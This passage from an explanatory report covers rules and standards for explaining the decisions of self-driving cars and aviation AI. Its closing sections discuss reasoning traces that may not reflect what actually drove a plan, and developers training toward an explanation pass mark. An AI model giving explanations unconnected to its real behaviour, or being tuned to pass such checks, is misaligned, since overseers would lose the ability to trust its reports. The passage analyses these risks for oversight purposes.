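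The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which the government must use when it assesses vehicles. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not require an explanation of a vehicle's individual decisions before authorisation, though the government could ask for one as evidence. After an incident, statutory inspectors can investigate the causes without assigning blame. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

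In the United States, no federal authority approves a driving system before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The American vote for the UN rules doesn't make them US law. NHTSA explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of them, and must notify the forum if it decides it can't.

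NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with public comments open until at least July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, testing methods and data recording, but none is specifically about explaining decisions.

### Aviation names explainability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the road regulators. In its concept paper for machine learning, EASA separates explainability from learning assurance (evidence that developers managed the data and training properly), two duties that car rules tend to combine.

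The 2024 version of the paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes two audiences:

- Pilots, air traffic controllers and other users need explanations during operation, in time to act on them.
- Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need explanations during development or after an event.

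A paper that EASA submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2026 similarly says that "users, organisations and authorities" need information to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It adds that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. Authorities are therefore one of the audiences for explanations, but this wording does not specify an experiment to show that an explanation is faithful.

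None of this was binding law by late 2026, and the concept paper is guidance. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that explainability is one element of the framework and that EASA would classify systems by how much authority they have. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

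Explanations in aviation start with users because many of the first systems will advise a pilot or controller, who has to decide whether to accept the advice. A driverless car has no such user, so the main audiences for explanations are the people who approve the car and those who investigate its crashes.

### Voluntary standards

Companies can follow technical standards without any legal duty to do so, and regulators sometimes accept compliance as evidence. Three standards bear on explanations.

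IEEE 7001 is a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems. It requires information about a system's decisions to be honest, relevant to their causes, and understandable to the audience. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several audiences, including users, certification bodies and accident investigators. Users can ask a system why it just did something at level 3, and what it would do in a given situation at level 4.

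The level 4 question is useful before release because a tester can check the answer. If a car answers that it would stop for a lone pedestrian, the tester can stage that scene. If the car does stop, this shows that the answer is a good guide to its behaviour, though the tester would still need an intervention to establish why it stopped.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It does not set a pass mark for driving performance or require any particular technology. A manufacturer can include explanation tests as evidence, and an assessor can object if the safety case makes a claim about the system's reasons without evidence.

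ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements, training data, testing and the argument that an AI component is safe enough. It is a "publicly available specification", which the International Organization for Standardization can issue faster than a full standard. Like UL 4600, it allows explanations as evidence in the safety argument, but it does not provide a ready-made test of their faithfulness.

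### What should a car be able to answer?

A group at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, asked what people would expect a self-driving car's software to be able to recall after a crash. In its scenario, the "Molly problem", a girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody inside hits her, and there are no witnesses.

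Several of its questions could be put to a car in simulation, where the tester knows exactly where Molly was at every moment.

| Question after the crash | Check before release |
|---|---|
| When did the car detect Molly? | Compare the answer with the moment she came into view |
| When did it recognise her as a person? | Repeat the scene with an object of similar size |
| When did it identify the risk of a collision? | Calculate when the two paths first conflicted |
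| What did it do, and when? | Compare the answer with the simulated car's movements |

The group also expected the software to record near misses. Testers can produce many of these in simulation, whereas fatal crashes are rare on the road.

These questions are mostly about what happened and when. They suit modular software, but an end-to-end model may have no single moment at which it "detected" Molly. Even if a probe of its internal values gave the right answer, the detection might have had almost no influence on the plan, as with Alpamayo-1.5 and stationary obstacles.

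The tester therefore also needs to ask whether the car would have done the same if Molly had not been there. Nobody can check this after a real crash, but in simulation the tester can remove her and run the scene again.

### Should the law require explanation tests?

Mutual recognition strengthens the case for requiring explanations. A car approved in one country can be sold in many others, including places where pedestrians more often cross when no other car is ahead of it, so its record in the first country may not predict how it behaves elsewhere. A legal duty could also secure the manufacturer's cooperation, which outside testers need to edit the car's reasoning trace or feed it altered camera images.

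The best argument against requiring explanations before approval is that the measures used to assess them are immature. Research groups that injected text into Alpamayo 1.5 got conflicting results, possibly because they inserted it differently. A fixed pass mark could make approval depend on such details. Human judges also disagree about whether a trace is reliable, and developers who know the pass mark can train towards it.

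Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least in simulation. Suppose a safety case relies on 30 claims about reasons, and each claim needs 200 scenes run twice, once in their original form and once altered. That makes 12,000 runs, or 200 hours on one simulator at a minute per run. If a person spends two minutes checking each of the 6,000 altered scenes for flaws, the checking takes another 200 hours. Repeating this for monthly updates would take 2,400 hours of checking a year, more than one full-time job. A large carmaker could easily afford that, but a small developer might not be able to, and track tests would cost far more.

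A badly written rule could also favour systems that generate text explanations. If authorities required a reasoning trace, a developer could comply by adding a component that describes each plan after it is made and has no effect on the driving. A model that produces only a trajectory would fail the requirement, even if it responded correctly to every pedestrian. The results for *TacitVLA* suggest that planning from text may add little, so the rule might exclude good designs for little benefit.

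Regulators can avoid this bias by requiring tests that change the scene, such as removing the pedestrian or the car ahead, because these work on any system. They could require tests of the trace only where the manufacturer relies on it, for example to monitor the car or investigate crashes. Because the measures are still unsettled, regulators could start by requiring manufacturers to report their method and results, and set a pass mark only once different laboratories get similar results for the same car.
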